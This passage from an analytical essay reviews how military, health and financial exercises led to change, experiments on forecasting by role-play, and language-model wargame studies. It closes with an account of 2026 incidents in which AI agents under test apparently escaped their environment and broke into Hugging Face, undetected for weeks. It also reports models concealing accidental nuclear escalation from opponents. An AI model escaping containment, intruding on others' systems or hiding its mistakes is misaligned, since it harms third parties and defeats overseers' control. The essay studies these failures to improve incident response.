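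The organisers put the ships back in play and then restricted what he could do. According to *Millennium Challenge 2002*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki, they ordered his forces to turn on their anti-aircraft radar so that the Americans could destroy it. They forbade him to shoot down the aircraft carrying the airborne assault troops, and told him to reveal where some of his units were.

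Some of this was reasonable. Thousands of people had travelled to practise operations that could not take place if the fleet stayed sunk. The U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002) mentions that Van Riper apparently wanted to use chemical weapons against an American force, but this was impossible because the force consisted of live troops. *How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006) sets the complaints beside Kernan's defence of the command on 17 September, when he said the event had been "first and foremost" an experiment.

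That defence makes the problem worse. Restarting a training exercise after a defeat lets more people train, but an experimenter who prevents an unwelcome result can no longer test the idea. The command could have recorded the ten-minute defeat as a finding about the concept and then run the rest of the event as training. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, the command acknowledged in its after-action report that it had constrained the opposing side so that the Americans would win.

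The opposing side's senior mentor had set out the same objection within days. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), dated 12 August, he gave his own assessment on each of the criteria by which the command had planned to judge its concepts. The report was secret, and the Pentagon released parts of it only in 2024. Years after the exercise, Van Riper was still asking for a public statement of how it had influenced the Pentagon's view of effects-based operations.

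The National Security Archive quotes a researcher who thought the report foreshadowed the challenges American forces faced in Iraq from 2003. The resemblance is general. In both cases a weaker enemy refused to fight on American terms, but Iraq did not sink a fleet.

The US Naval Institute compares the episode with a Japanese wargame held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. Several Japanese carriers sank in the wargame, but the umpires cancelled the losses to avoid offending the officers who had planned the battle. Japan then lost four carriers at Midway.

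### Eligible Receiver: attacks on defence networks

In 1997, the exercise Eligible Receiver 97 tested whether the Pentagon and related agencies could protect the computer networks and the civilian power and telephone companies that the American armed forces depended on. At the time, nobody had mounted a serious attack on them.

A red team from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. It used hackers' techniques to target military command systems and civilian infrastructure. The organisers added mock hostage seizures and special operations raids so that officials had to deal with a cyberattack during a wider crisis. The State and Justice Departments and some of the infrastructure companies also took part.

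The red team's success convinced senior officials that the threat was real. The National Security Archive, which has published declassified documents on the exercise, says it led directly to the organisation that later became US Cyber Command. The exercise also informed the Marsh Report, an influential study of how to protect critical infrastructure.

The changes attributed "directly" to the exercise were spread over more than a decade. The Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks at the end of 1998, but Cyber Command didn't begin work until 2010. Real intruders also broke into Pentagon systems in 1998, which might well have persuaded officials whom the exercise had not. The exercise probably mattered most because it came before the real attacks, so officials had already seen what an intruder could do and knew that no single organisation was in charge of stopping one.

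Its results were also harder to dispute than those of the Sigma games, whose critics could say that the players had misjudged Hanoi. A commander can't say that the attackers misunderstood his network once they have broken into it. His best objection is that the National Security Agency employs some of the most skilled hackers in the world, and that Cuba might not have managed the same attack. That affects how urgent the repair is, but the weakness exists either way. Outsiders can't check how many of the weaknesses the Pentagon repaired, because so little about the exercise is public.

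### Crimson Contagion: an influenza pandemic

In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) tested the national plan for a severe influenza pandemic. Under the plan, HHS would lead the response, and other federal agencies, states and hospitals would each have a role.

According to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019), HHS staff held an internal tabletop exercise in January, Chicago and Illinois held one in April, federal agencies met for a seminar in May, and the full exercise ran from 13 to 16 August. In the scenario, tourists carried a new strain of H7N9 influenza out of China. The exercise began 47 days into the outbreak, when forecasts already showed 110 million Americans falling ill. The draft report's other estimates were 7.7 million people in hospital and 586,000 deaths, according to Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia.

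HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes an exercise in which players discovered that the federal government didn't have enough money for a severe pandemic and that agencies were unsure of one another's roles. HHS also struggled to give hospitals accurate and relevant information. The report's key findings begin with legal powers, funding and planning.

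HuffPost, relaying an investigation by the New York Times, reports that the Trump administration did little about many of these lessons. The short time available weakens this criticism somewhat. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) appeared in October and the final version in January 2020, the month doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. A government could not have passed a law, bought the supplies and retrained the hospitals between August and January, but it could have settled in a few weeks which department would run the response.

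The department also lacked the power to fix the most important problems it found. Only Congress could provide the money or change the legal powers, and the confusion over roles involved agencies that HHS did not control and that were not obliged to act on an after-action report addressed to HHS.

According to the National Academies, several American agencies require after-action reports from the health bodies they fund or oversee, but there is no standard method for writing them. These reports may also be weak because fear of liability discourages frankness. If a hospital records that its staff couldn't find the ventilators, anyone who later sues it can use that as evidence. The hospital may therefore prefer to write that "communication could improve", but no one can check a year later whether it has.

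The Ebola outbreak of 2014 led to much more action than Crimson Contagion, an exercise that simulated an epidemic with over half a million deaths. Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency funding for the outbreak, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, and some of that money supported the HHS office that later ran the exercise. Crimson Contagion led to no comparable funding before COVID-19 arrived.

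### Security tests that regulators supervise

Since 2014, British financial regulators have used a programme called CBEST to test whether banks, insurers and the firms that run payment and trading systems can withstand a serious cyberattack. They also check whether a firm notices the attack and how it responds.

Testers first gather intelligence on who might attack a particular firm and how. They then imitate those attackers against the firm's live systems, which is riskier than using a copy but makes the result harder to dismiss as artificial. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021) explains that testers tailor the attacks to each firm's threats and vulnerabilities. The Bank addressed the report to the senior manager responsible for cyber security at each firm, so the regulator had one person at each firm to ask about progress.

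The regulators publish the common weaknesses every year so that other firms can look for them too. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) encourages firms to correct similar weaknesses, brief their senior executives and use the findings in their internal audits. The yearly report is advice, and A&O Shearman's *UK regulators publish joint 2025 CBEST thematic report* (2026) points out that the latest one, published in January 2026, added no new requirements. The pressure on a tested firm comes from its supervisors, who know what the testers found.

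Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms that authorities select to undergo a test of this kind at least every three years. A firm must also give the authority its plan for fixing the weaknesses the testers find.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) calls the CBEST programme highly effective. Yet American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports the regulators' statement that they still find gaps in basic defences. After more than ten years of testing, firms were still slow to install security updates and weak at controlling who could log in.

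Even a programme that worked perfectly could report the same weakness every year. Suppose regulators test 15 of 60 firms a year, and every firm is slow to install updates until it is tested, then fixes the problem soon afterwards. The annual report would describe the same weakness four years in a row, even though the number of vulnerable firms had fallen from 60 to none. Attackers also change their methods, so a firm can pass one test and fail the next without having become careless. It would be more useful to compare the first and second tests of the same firm, but the yearly summaries don't include that comparison.

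The public also cannot see the attacks that the repairs prevented. Of the six cases, the financial tests have the strongest arrangements for follow-through, but no famous event proves their worth.

### The false alarm of November 1979

Exercises can also cause the kind of crisis they are meant to prepare for, as one did on 9 November 1979. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) reproduces Robert Gates's account of the incident. At three in the morning, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's National Security Advisor, and told him that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way to the United States. Brzezinski was about to call the President when he learned that the alarm was false.

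The missile warning was false. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had put a training tape simulating a large Soviet attack into a computer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system. In both accounts, staff elsewhere received made-up data that looked like a real warning.

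Accounts differ on how the military responded. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes missile crews on the highest alert and bomber crews boarding their aircraft before satellites failed to confirm any launch. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* relies on an account from the time in which American diplomats acknowledged that air defence fighters took off but denied that any strategic nuclear unit raised its alert. The diplomats had reason to play down the incident because the Soviet Union had complained about it. The sources agree that checks exposed the error in about six minutes.

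NORAD then changed its procedures so that training tapes could not run on the main warning system. That dealt with one cause of false warnings, but its computers sent more in 1980. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, said that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

Rivals can also misread an exercise. During Able Archer, a NATO command exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual measures to prepare for war. A later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared that the exercise concealed a real attack, though the reviewers were unsure how high in the leadership that fear reached.

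Eurasia Review applies the lesson of 1979 to armed forces that now use AI to write and analyse their exercises. In its invented example, one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The exercise label is lost along the way, and an officer sees three reports that agree but all come from the same fictional strike. The article recommends labels that survive copying and summarising, and permissions for exercise software that expire when the exercise ends. It also suggests that organisers deliberately remove a label to test whether anyone notices before a fictional order reaches a real unit. None of the recent exercises it discusses reported such a breach.

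### Why some exercises led to changes

Letting the opposing team choose its own moves helps players find something worth acting on, but doesn't ensure that anyone acts. The players representing North Vietnam were free to resist, and their resistance had no effect on the bombing. Van Riper exposed a weakness in the concept while he was free to choose his moves, and the organisers responded by restricting them.

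Having powerful players is also not enough to make a game influential. Weinberger's part in Proud Prophet may explain its influence, if it had any, but LeMay and Bundy took part in the Sigma series and attacked the games afterward. Publicity hasn't been enough either. Schneider and Ganz note that recent games about a war over Taiwan included members of Congress as players and received wide press coverage, but when they wrote, the United States had not increased its munitions stocks as the results suggested it should.

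It matters more who has to act on a finding, and what that person would have to give up.

| Exercise | Who had to act | What acting required |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma | The President | Giving up a policy to which he saw no alternative |
| Proud Prophet | The Defense Secretary | Revising nuclear war plans |
| Millennium Challenge | Joint Forces Command | Doubting the concept it was promoting |
| Eligible Receiver | The Defense Department | Repairing networks and putting someone in charge of them |
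| Crimson Contagion | HHS, other agencies, states and Congress | New money, clearer legal powers and agreed roles |
| Financial security tests | A senior manager at each firm | Repairing particular weaknesses |

The financial tests have most of the features that the other exercises lack. Someone at the firm is responsible for each repair, a supervisor expects it, and another test may follow. EU law requires all this. Crimson Contagion, by contrast, divided responsibility among bodies that could each wait for the others. The real pandemic arrived five months later, which shows why a deadline matters.

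Repeating an exercise after a fix shows whether the fix worked. The Pentagon repeated the Sigma games without changing anything in between, so the second game in 1964 could only expose more senior people to the same warning.

This explanation may be incomplete. The exercises in the table with the best follow-through mostly produced recommendations that an organisation could carry out without admitting that its main policy was wrong, such as a bank installing updates. A deadline and a named official would probably not have persuaded President Johnson to accept the loss of South Vietnam. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of good follow-through from the effect of easy remedies.

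Before an exercise, organisers can ask the decision-maker to write down which result would change the plan and what would replace it. This makes the exercise more likely to lead to a change, even when the remedy is difficult to carry out. Joint Forces Command, for example, would have had to say in advance how the sinking of its fleet would affect its concept. President Johnson's advisers would have had to choose a second-best policy before learning that they needed one.

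### The warnings that people remember

These cases can't show how often exercises get things right, because people tend to retell the story of a game only when its warning comes true.

Suppose officials hold 200 exercises, each with one main warning, and 40 of the warnings prove correct. Decades later, writers still discuss 30 of the correct warnings but only five of the 160 wrong ones. Someone reading the literature would then find that 30 of 35 warnings, or 86%, were correct, although the true rate across all 200 exercises was 20%.

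The same selection happens inside a single game. The Sigma players' guesses about dates became famous because they matched what happened. Warnings that didn't come true get much less attention, such as the players' fear that a wider war might bring in Chinese armies, as had happened in Korea. China sent support troops to North Vietnam but did not enter the war on that scale. This doesn't prove the players wrong, since a risk can be real without the event happening.

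Crimson Contagion seems prophetic partly because its organisers used an ordinary planning assumption, that travellers would spread a respiratory virus from China. They prepared for influenza, for which vaccines and antiviral drugs already existed, but the country then faced a coronavirus, for which neither existed. If neither H7N9 nor any other virus had caused a pandemic, the exercise would now be largely forgotten.

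Some forgotten games may also have wrongly reassured officials about a plan that later failed. Such a game embarrasses the people who ran it, and they often control the records. If the command had kept Millennium Challenge entirely secret, its report could have been counted as another confirmation of the concept.

To calculate a reliable success rate for its games, a ministry would have to record each game's main predictions before anyone knew the outcome, keep the records of every game, and have someone other than the organisers score them. Few of the archives that historians use contain such records, which is one reason researchers have turned to controlled experiments to measure how well games predict.

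## Experiments on wargaming, with human and AI players

When the New Zealand government split up its state electricity generator in 1999, Contact Energy, a private company, wanted to know how the new firms would behave. Its executives role-played the managers of the generating companies in a series of trading simulations. They ignored the result because it contradicted what they believed about the market. One of the company's managers later told Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, that the role-play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". People may remember this story only because the warning came true. Green therefore tested role-play on a set of conflicts with known outcomes and counted its wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

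### Whether role-play predicts decisions

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three methods of forecasting the decisions made in six real disputes. Everyone received the same description of a dispute and chose from the same list of possible decisions, including the one the parties had made. Some participants, mostly students, judged which decision was most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, could use any technique they liked. Others, also mostly students, acted out the dispute in groups, and each group's decision was its forecast.

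In a simulated pay dispute between nurses and their management, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The two sides met and could withdraw for private discussions. If they had not settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Most groups took 45 minutes to an hour, and 18 of the 22 reached the same settlement as in the real dispute.

Across the six disputes, the role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37%, and people using unaided judgement 28%, about the same as guessing. Critics suggested that other kinds of conflict might suit game theorists better. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three disputes of types that game theorists had chosen to study. The combined results cover eight disputes and are given as percentages of correct forecasts.

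| Dispute | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel plant investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
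| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Few people expected these results. Before hearing them, 77 academics, students, managers and others typically guessed that game theorists would be right half the time and novice role-players 40% of the time.

The table omits the original dispute in which game theorists did best, where a drug company's board had to decide what to do about a harmful product and nobody played the customers. Game theorists were right in 84% of their forecasts and role-players in 76%. Green had a reason to leave it out, since the later study was about conflicts in which the parties interact, but the omission lowers the game theorists' average for the original disputes from 37% to 28%. An intelligence explosion would involve both kinds of decision. Two governments negotiating a pause would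 resemble the disputes in the table. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous model might resemble the drug company's board, and an analyst who works out the incentives may forecast its decision as well as a game would.

Role-players predicted the outcome more accurately than game theorists in all eight disputes, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. But eight is a small sample, and only one of the disputes was between states. In that dispute, Iraq and Syria massed troops on their border in 1975 after Syria began filling a reservoir on the Euphrates. Nine of ten role-play groups predicted the outcome, as did six of eight game theorists. That difference is too small to show which method is better for an international crisis.

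The game theorists may have forecast less accurately than they could have. Green e-mailed 558 people, and only 21 sent forecasts for the first study. They were unpaid and spent about 40 minutes on each dispute. Six of those who declined thought it inappropriate to apply game theory to such problems. However, forecasters with more experience did no better, and neither did those who spent longer. Armstrong (2002) remarked in *Assessing Game Theory* that forecasting studies seldom find such large improvements. He was not independent of the research, because Green took the role-play results for four of the original six disputes from Armstrong's work.

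A larger difficulty in applying these results to AI is that Green's participants chose from three to six options, one of which was certain to be right. Nobody can write such a list for an intelligence explosion. The people who described the disputes may also have known how they ended, and might have included details that only seemed important afterwards. Both problems affect all three methods, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the 62% figure.

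Green also tested single decisions, whereas an AI exercise usually involves several in a row. If each of three successive decisions has a 62% chance of matching reality, the chance that all three match is 24%. According to *Assessing Game Theory Role Playing and Unaided Judgment*, role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to a large change. A negotiation between the US and China over an AI pause fits that description better than an exercise in which 40 people play companies, investors and governments.

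Running the same game several times improves the forecast. When Green combined all the groups' forecasts for each dispute, role-play was right in seven of the eight. This supports RAND's preference for short games with many groups. Green's doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters predict how a conflict will end from the outcomes of similar past conflicts. These forecasts were right 45% of the time. An analyst without the time or money for a game could use this method for a trade dispute or an arms treaty, but would find few past events that resemble an intelligence explosion.

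### Changing one condition at a time

Green's studies measure how often a group reaches the right decision, but they can't show which feature of a situation led to that decision. Experimental wargames are designed to show this. Organisers change a single condition for some groups, chosen at random.

In 2023, Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published the results of a game of this type in which 580 players faced a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The organisers varied whether players had a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system and whether their own system had a similar weakness.

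Schneider and her colleagues found no immediate push towards nuclear use among players who knew their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to hacking. Strategists had worried that leaders in this position would strike before they lost control of the system. The more serious danger came from players who could hack the rival, because confidence in the cyber weapon encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces more aggressively. Players with a vulnerable system were also more inclined to let subordinates or machines make launch decisions, which raises the risk of an accident.

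These findings bear on deterrence by threat of sabotage. A government with secret access to a rival's AI data centres might become bolder in the rest of the crisis, and the rival might respond by automating its defences. This extrapolates from a game about nuclear command, but organisers of AI exercises could test it by telling half their groups that they can disable the rival's model.

Testing whether a rule changes the outcome takes more games than most organisers can run. Suppose agreements collapse in 80% of AI race games under the present rules, and in 50% when all the teams can win together. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, organisers would need about 39 games under each rule, or 78 in total. *Intelligence Rising*'s designers took four years to run 43 games. A larger effect would take fewer games to detect, but organisers don't know the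 size of the effect before they start.

### Replacing the players with language models

Language models are cheap enough to play hundreds of wargames, but they can stand in for human players only if they behave enough like them. An early comparison, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), gave national security experts and language models the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions. The human and simulated players agreed on about half of the actions and differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model.

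The models' aggressiveness and the number of actions they chose also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or simply state the team's moves. The written discussions contained little real exchange between the players. The simulations also failed to reflect differences in the human players' backgrounds and preferences, so a simulated general and a simulated diplomat may give much the same advice. This is a serious limitation for exercises like RAND's, which gain much of their value from repeating a game with different kinds of people.

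The models in that comparison are now several generations old. Later models may imitate people better, but researchers would have to repeat the comparison to find out.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play against one another: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the two players led fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games ran for a total of 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of written reasoning.

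Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an action and chose one to take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a hidden score from −95 to 1,000. The side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

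Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

The 95% figure counts every game in which either side reached a score of 450, the level of a limited nuclear strike. But two of the actions above that level, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities rather than strikes, so the total may include games in which nobody fired a weapon. Counting whole games also makes nuclear use look more frequent than it was. Outside final turns, models chose actions at or above 450 only 28 times, out of roughly 650 choices in the tournament.

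Some escalation was accidental. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. Only the model that had made the move was informed of the change. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, which is unsurprising because, at 10% a move, 20 such moves have an 88% chance of producing at least one accident.

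Three actions reached full strategic nuclear war. Two were GPT-5.2's, but each time it had chosen a lower level of action and an accident escalated it. Gemini chose the third deliberately, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side believed the other was about to strike. Several of the paper's footnotes contradict its main text by describing GPT-5.2 as having chosen full nuclear war. The paper also gives the number of comeback victories as eight games in one place and twelve in another. These inconsistencies don't affect the broad results, but they make the finer breakdowns less reliable.

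No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the instructions prompted it to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. The Robot Insurgency players feared a similar problem when they asked for ways to distinguish an accident from an attack. If governments use AI advisers in a crisis, they could test whether those advisers recommend admitting a mistake.

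### What the rules and deadlines did

The scoring rewarded escalation. A side that chose a milder action than its opponent lost ground, so the models had little reason to make concessions. They never used any of the eight options for withdrawal or surrender. Nuclear war wore down each side's forces, but the score did not count civilian deaths, ruined cities or harm to a leader's family. The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" because defeat meant the end of the nation.

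Payne takes the results as evidence that the taboo against nuclear weapons hardly constrains these models. That may be right, but the tournament had no human players, so it can't show how far people would have escalated under the same rules. Human players also lost control in the American wargame where both sides tried to keep a nuclear war limited. To find out how much of the escalation was due to the models rather than the scoring, Payne could give the same scenarios to groups of officials, or change the rules so that any nuclear use counted as a loss for both sides.

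The most striking result is that GPT-5.2 won more often and escalated further in games with a deadline. In nine open-ended games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory then would win. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, to 900. If deadlines made no difference and its six wins were spread at random across its twelve games, it would lose all four open-ended games about 3% of the time.

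Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. The open-ended scenarios were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included threats of invasion and a coup. The change in GPT-5.2's play could therefore come from the deadline, the danger in the story, or both. Running the same coup scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

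The last turn probably matters in any case, as it does in *Intelligence Rising*, because a losing player has no later chance to recover. An intelligence explosion might also make leaders believe that a rival's lead is about to become permanent. A developer that tests an AI adviser only in open-ended scenarios could therefore miss how it behaves when leaders think they have little time left to catch up.

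Payne's scenarios are extreme, and he considers 21 games too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding. The choice of models also limits the results. Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, Sonnet and Flash are smaller and cheaper than their developers' largest models, and newer systems have replaced all three models tested. The results show how these models played under particular instructions, so governments that use other models would need to run the tournament again.

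None of this was about an agreement on AI, but an earlier tournament by Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros comes closer because it used a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model exploited co-operative opponents, while OpenAI's kept co-operating even with hostile ones and did badly as a result. Anthropic's adapted to its opponent. If a researcher simulated a pause with these models, it might hold or collapse depending on which company's model played China. The researcher would learn something useful about the models, but nothing about how the Chinese government would behave.

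### Snow Globe and automated games

Payne's models chose from a fixed list, whereas players in most AI exercises can propose anything. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit company that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, built Snow Globe, a system for open-ended games. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes its three kinds of software agent. Player agents respond to events, and each can have a "persona", a written description of its outlook. Team agents combine several players' views into one response. A control agent collects the moves and decides what happens, as a human facilitator would. A person can take the place of any player agent.

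*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan et al., 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025. Six players, each with an AI assistant, responded to a fictional geopolitical crisis. They could choose among assistants that differed in whether they favored the most or least aggressive course, focused on immediate or long-term problems, and gave detailed plans or broad goals. The players used the assistants to understand the scenario, find facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

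Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Schelling thought it took an opponent to come up with such ideas, but these answers suggest that software sometimes can. Probably only four of the six people answered, since three-quarters of five or six is not a whole number. The survey didn't establish whether the new ideas were any good. All the respondents thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but this was an impression and didn't involve checking its answers.

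Brennan and colleagues also found that the underlying model can affect a game. In earlier tests, Mistral 7B, a small model, often favoured diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. A larger model did this less. An organiser who used Mistral 7B to play a hostile government might mistake the model's tendency to negotiate for a sign that the government was open to a deal.

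Automation makes it practical to run a game hundreds of times, then change one condition and run it hundreds more. Brennan and colleagues list repeated runs among Snow Globe's uses, as a way to anticipate possible outcomes and their side effects, but report no results from such a series. More runs reduce the effect of chance but don't correct a bias present in every run, such as a preference for negotiation or a control agent that always lets cyberattacks succeed.

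In-Q-Tel has connected Snow Globe to a collection of 496 historical crises, which researchers could use to check its predictions as Green checked his students'. But Green excluded people who correctly identified a dispute. A language model was probably trained on accounts of many of these crises and could reproduce their outcomes from memory. Changing the names might not disguise a crisis as well known as the Cuban missile crisis. A fairer test would use crises that began after the model's training ended, but there would be few of those.

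### How much repetition can show

A series of games without a particular failure can be weak evidence that the failure is unlikely. If a failure occurs in a share p of all games, and the games are independent, the chance that it appears in none of n games is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest failure rate consistent with n failure-free games at 95% confidence.

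| Games without the failure | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even if none of the four Robot Insurgency groups had mentioned the compromised telephones, as many as half of all similar groups might still have thought of them, at 95% confidence. RAND's 26 games on loss of control are less reassuring than they look because they were divided among five scenarios. A failure that could appear in only one scenario had about five chances to occur, and if it appeared in none of those five games, its rate could still be as high as 45%. No team postponed its final deployment over imminent safety concerns in 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, but at the same confidence level, a team might still do so in as many as 7% of games with the same rules and similar players.

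The same reasoning applies to Payne's models. Claude never reached full nuclear war in 14 appearances, and Payne describes this as a bright line. But with so few appearances, the true rate could still be as high as 19%, even in the same scenarios.

Real series of games reveal less than these figures suggest, because games that share designers, facilitators and players aren't independent. For example, if a facilitator never thinks to ask whether the telephones work, running more games won't make her more likely to discover that they don't.

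If ρ is the correlation between games in the same series, n games carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for AI exercises, but if it is 0.2, 43 games carry about as much information as 4.6 independent games, and a failure that never appeared in them could still have a true rate as high as about 48%. With that correlation, games from the same organisers would never carry more information than five independent games, however many were run.

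New organisers would help much more. If four unconnected groups each wrote their own game and ran it 11 times, with the same correlation within each group, their 44 games would provide as much information as nearly 15 independent ones, and the highest possible rate would fall to about 18%. Automated games have the same limit. A thousand runs with one model as every player and as the judge may provide only as much information as a handful of independent games, so a researcher with a fixed budget would learn more by varying the model, the judge and the scenario's author than by adding runs.

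## What the real incidents of 2026 show about the exercises' assumptions

The incidents of July 2026 provide a check on the games that doesn't depend on their designers. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. By the end of the month, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Nobody died, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, so the incidents can't show how a superintelligence would behave or what two governments would do when close to war. But we can see how quickly people noticed that something was wrong, found out whose system was responsible and stopped it.

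### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published before it knew whose agents had attacked it.

| Date in 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
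| 27 June | After a security alert, on-call staff at OpenAI advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal server, rebuild it and restart the tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
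| 19 July | Another alert reaches OpenAI's staff, who begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the intrusion to OpenAI's agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models involved |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

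### Alerts that didn't stop the tests

RAND's Robot Insurgency begins with 26 people dead, so its players never have to decide whether anything is wrong. Before the attack, OpenAI's staff had three chances to make that decision, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but none led to a lasting stop. In June, the responders even worked out that agents in a hacking test were using an internal server to exchange messages.

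According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about those messages or understand their importance, although two groups of their colleagues had already seen them. OpenAI had an AI safety incident response plan, but it now acknowledges that agents can behave in ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The exercises and the written plans were right about this weakness. Somani and colleagues had found the same lack of clear thresholds across the industry a year earlier, and it delayed the officials in the three European exercises.

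The early signs look clearer in hindsight. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents probably gets many odd alerts, most of them harmless, and stopping a test for each one would be expensive. Players in an exercise, however, can assume an alert matters, because nobody would have invited them to discuss a false alarm. Organisers could make the exercise more realistic by giving a team 40 alerts, only one of which matters, and asking which tests to stop.

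Exercises could also start at less convenient times. RAND's players arrive at an agreed hour with two hours set aside. Going by the dates in OpenAI's report, all three security alerts came on a weekend, the last at about 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where the company is based.

### Finding out whose agents they were

Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion within a few days of the first break-in. It used AI to pick out the suspicious activity and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It estimates that this took hours instead of days. In every run of Robot Insurgency, some players had argued that only AI-based defences could cope with such an attack. This incident supports their view, at least for working out what had happened.

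Hugging Face also had a problem that those players didn't report. The safeguards on the leading commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because the evidence it needed to analyse consisted of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it. If American officials had suspected China, as the Robot Insurgency players did, they might have hesitated to rely on a Chinese model for the investigation.

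By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack but not which model they ran on. OpenAI called the next day, as a worried customer. Three days later, after an internal alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies identified the model by combining their evidence, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it.

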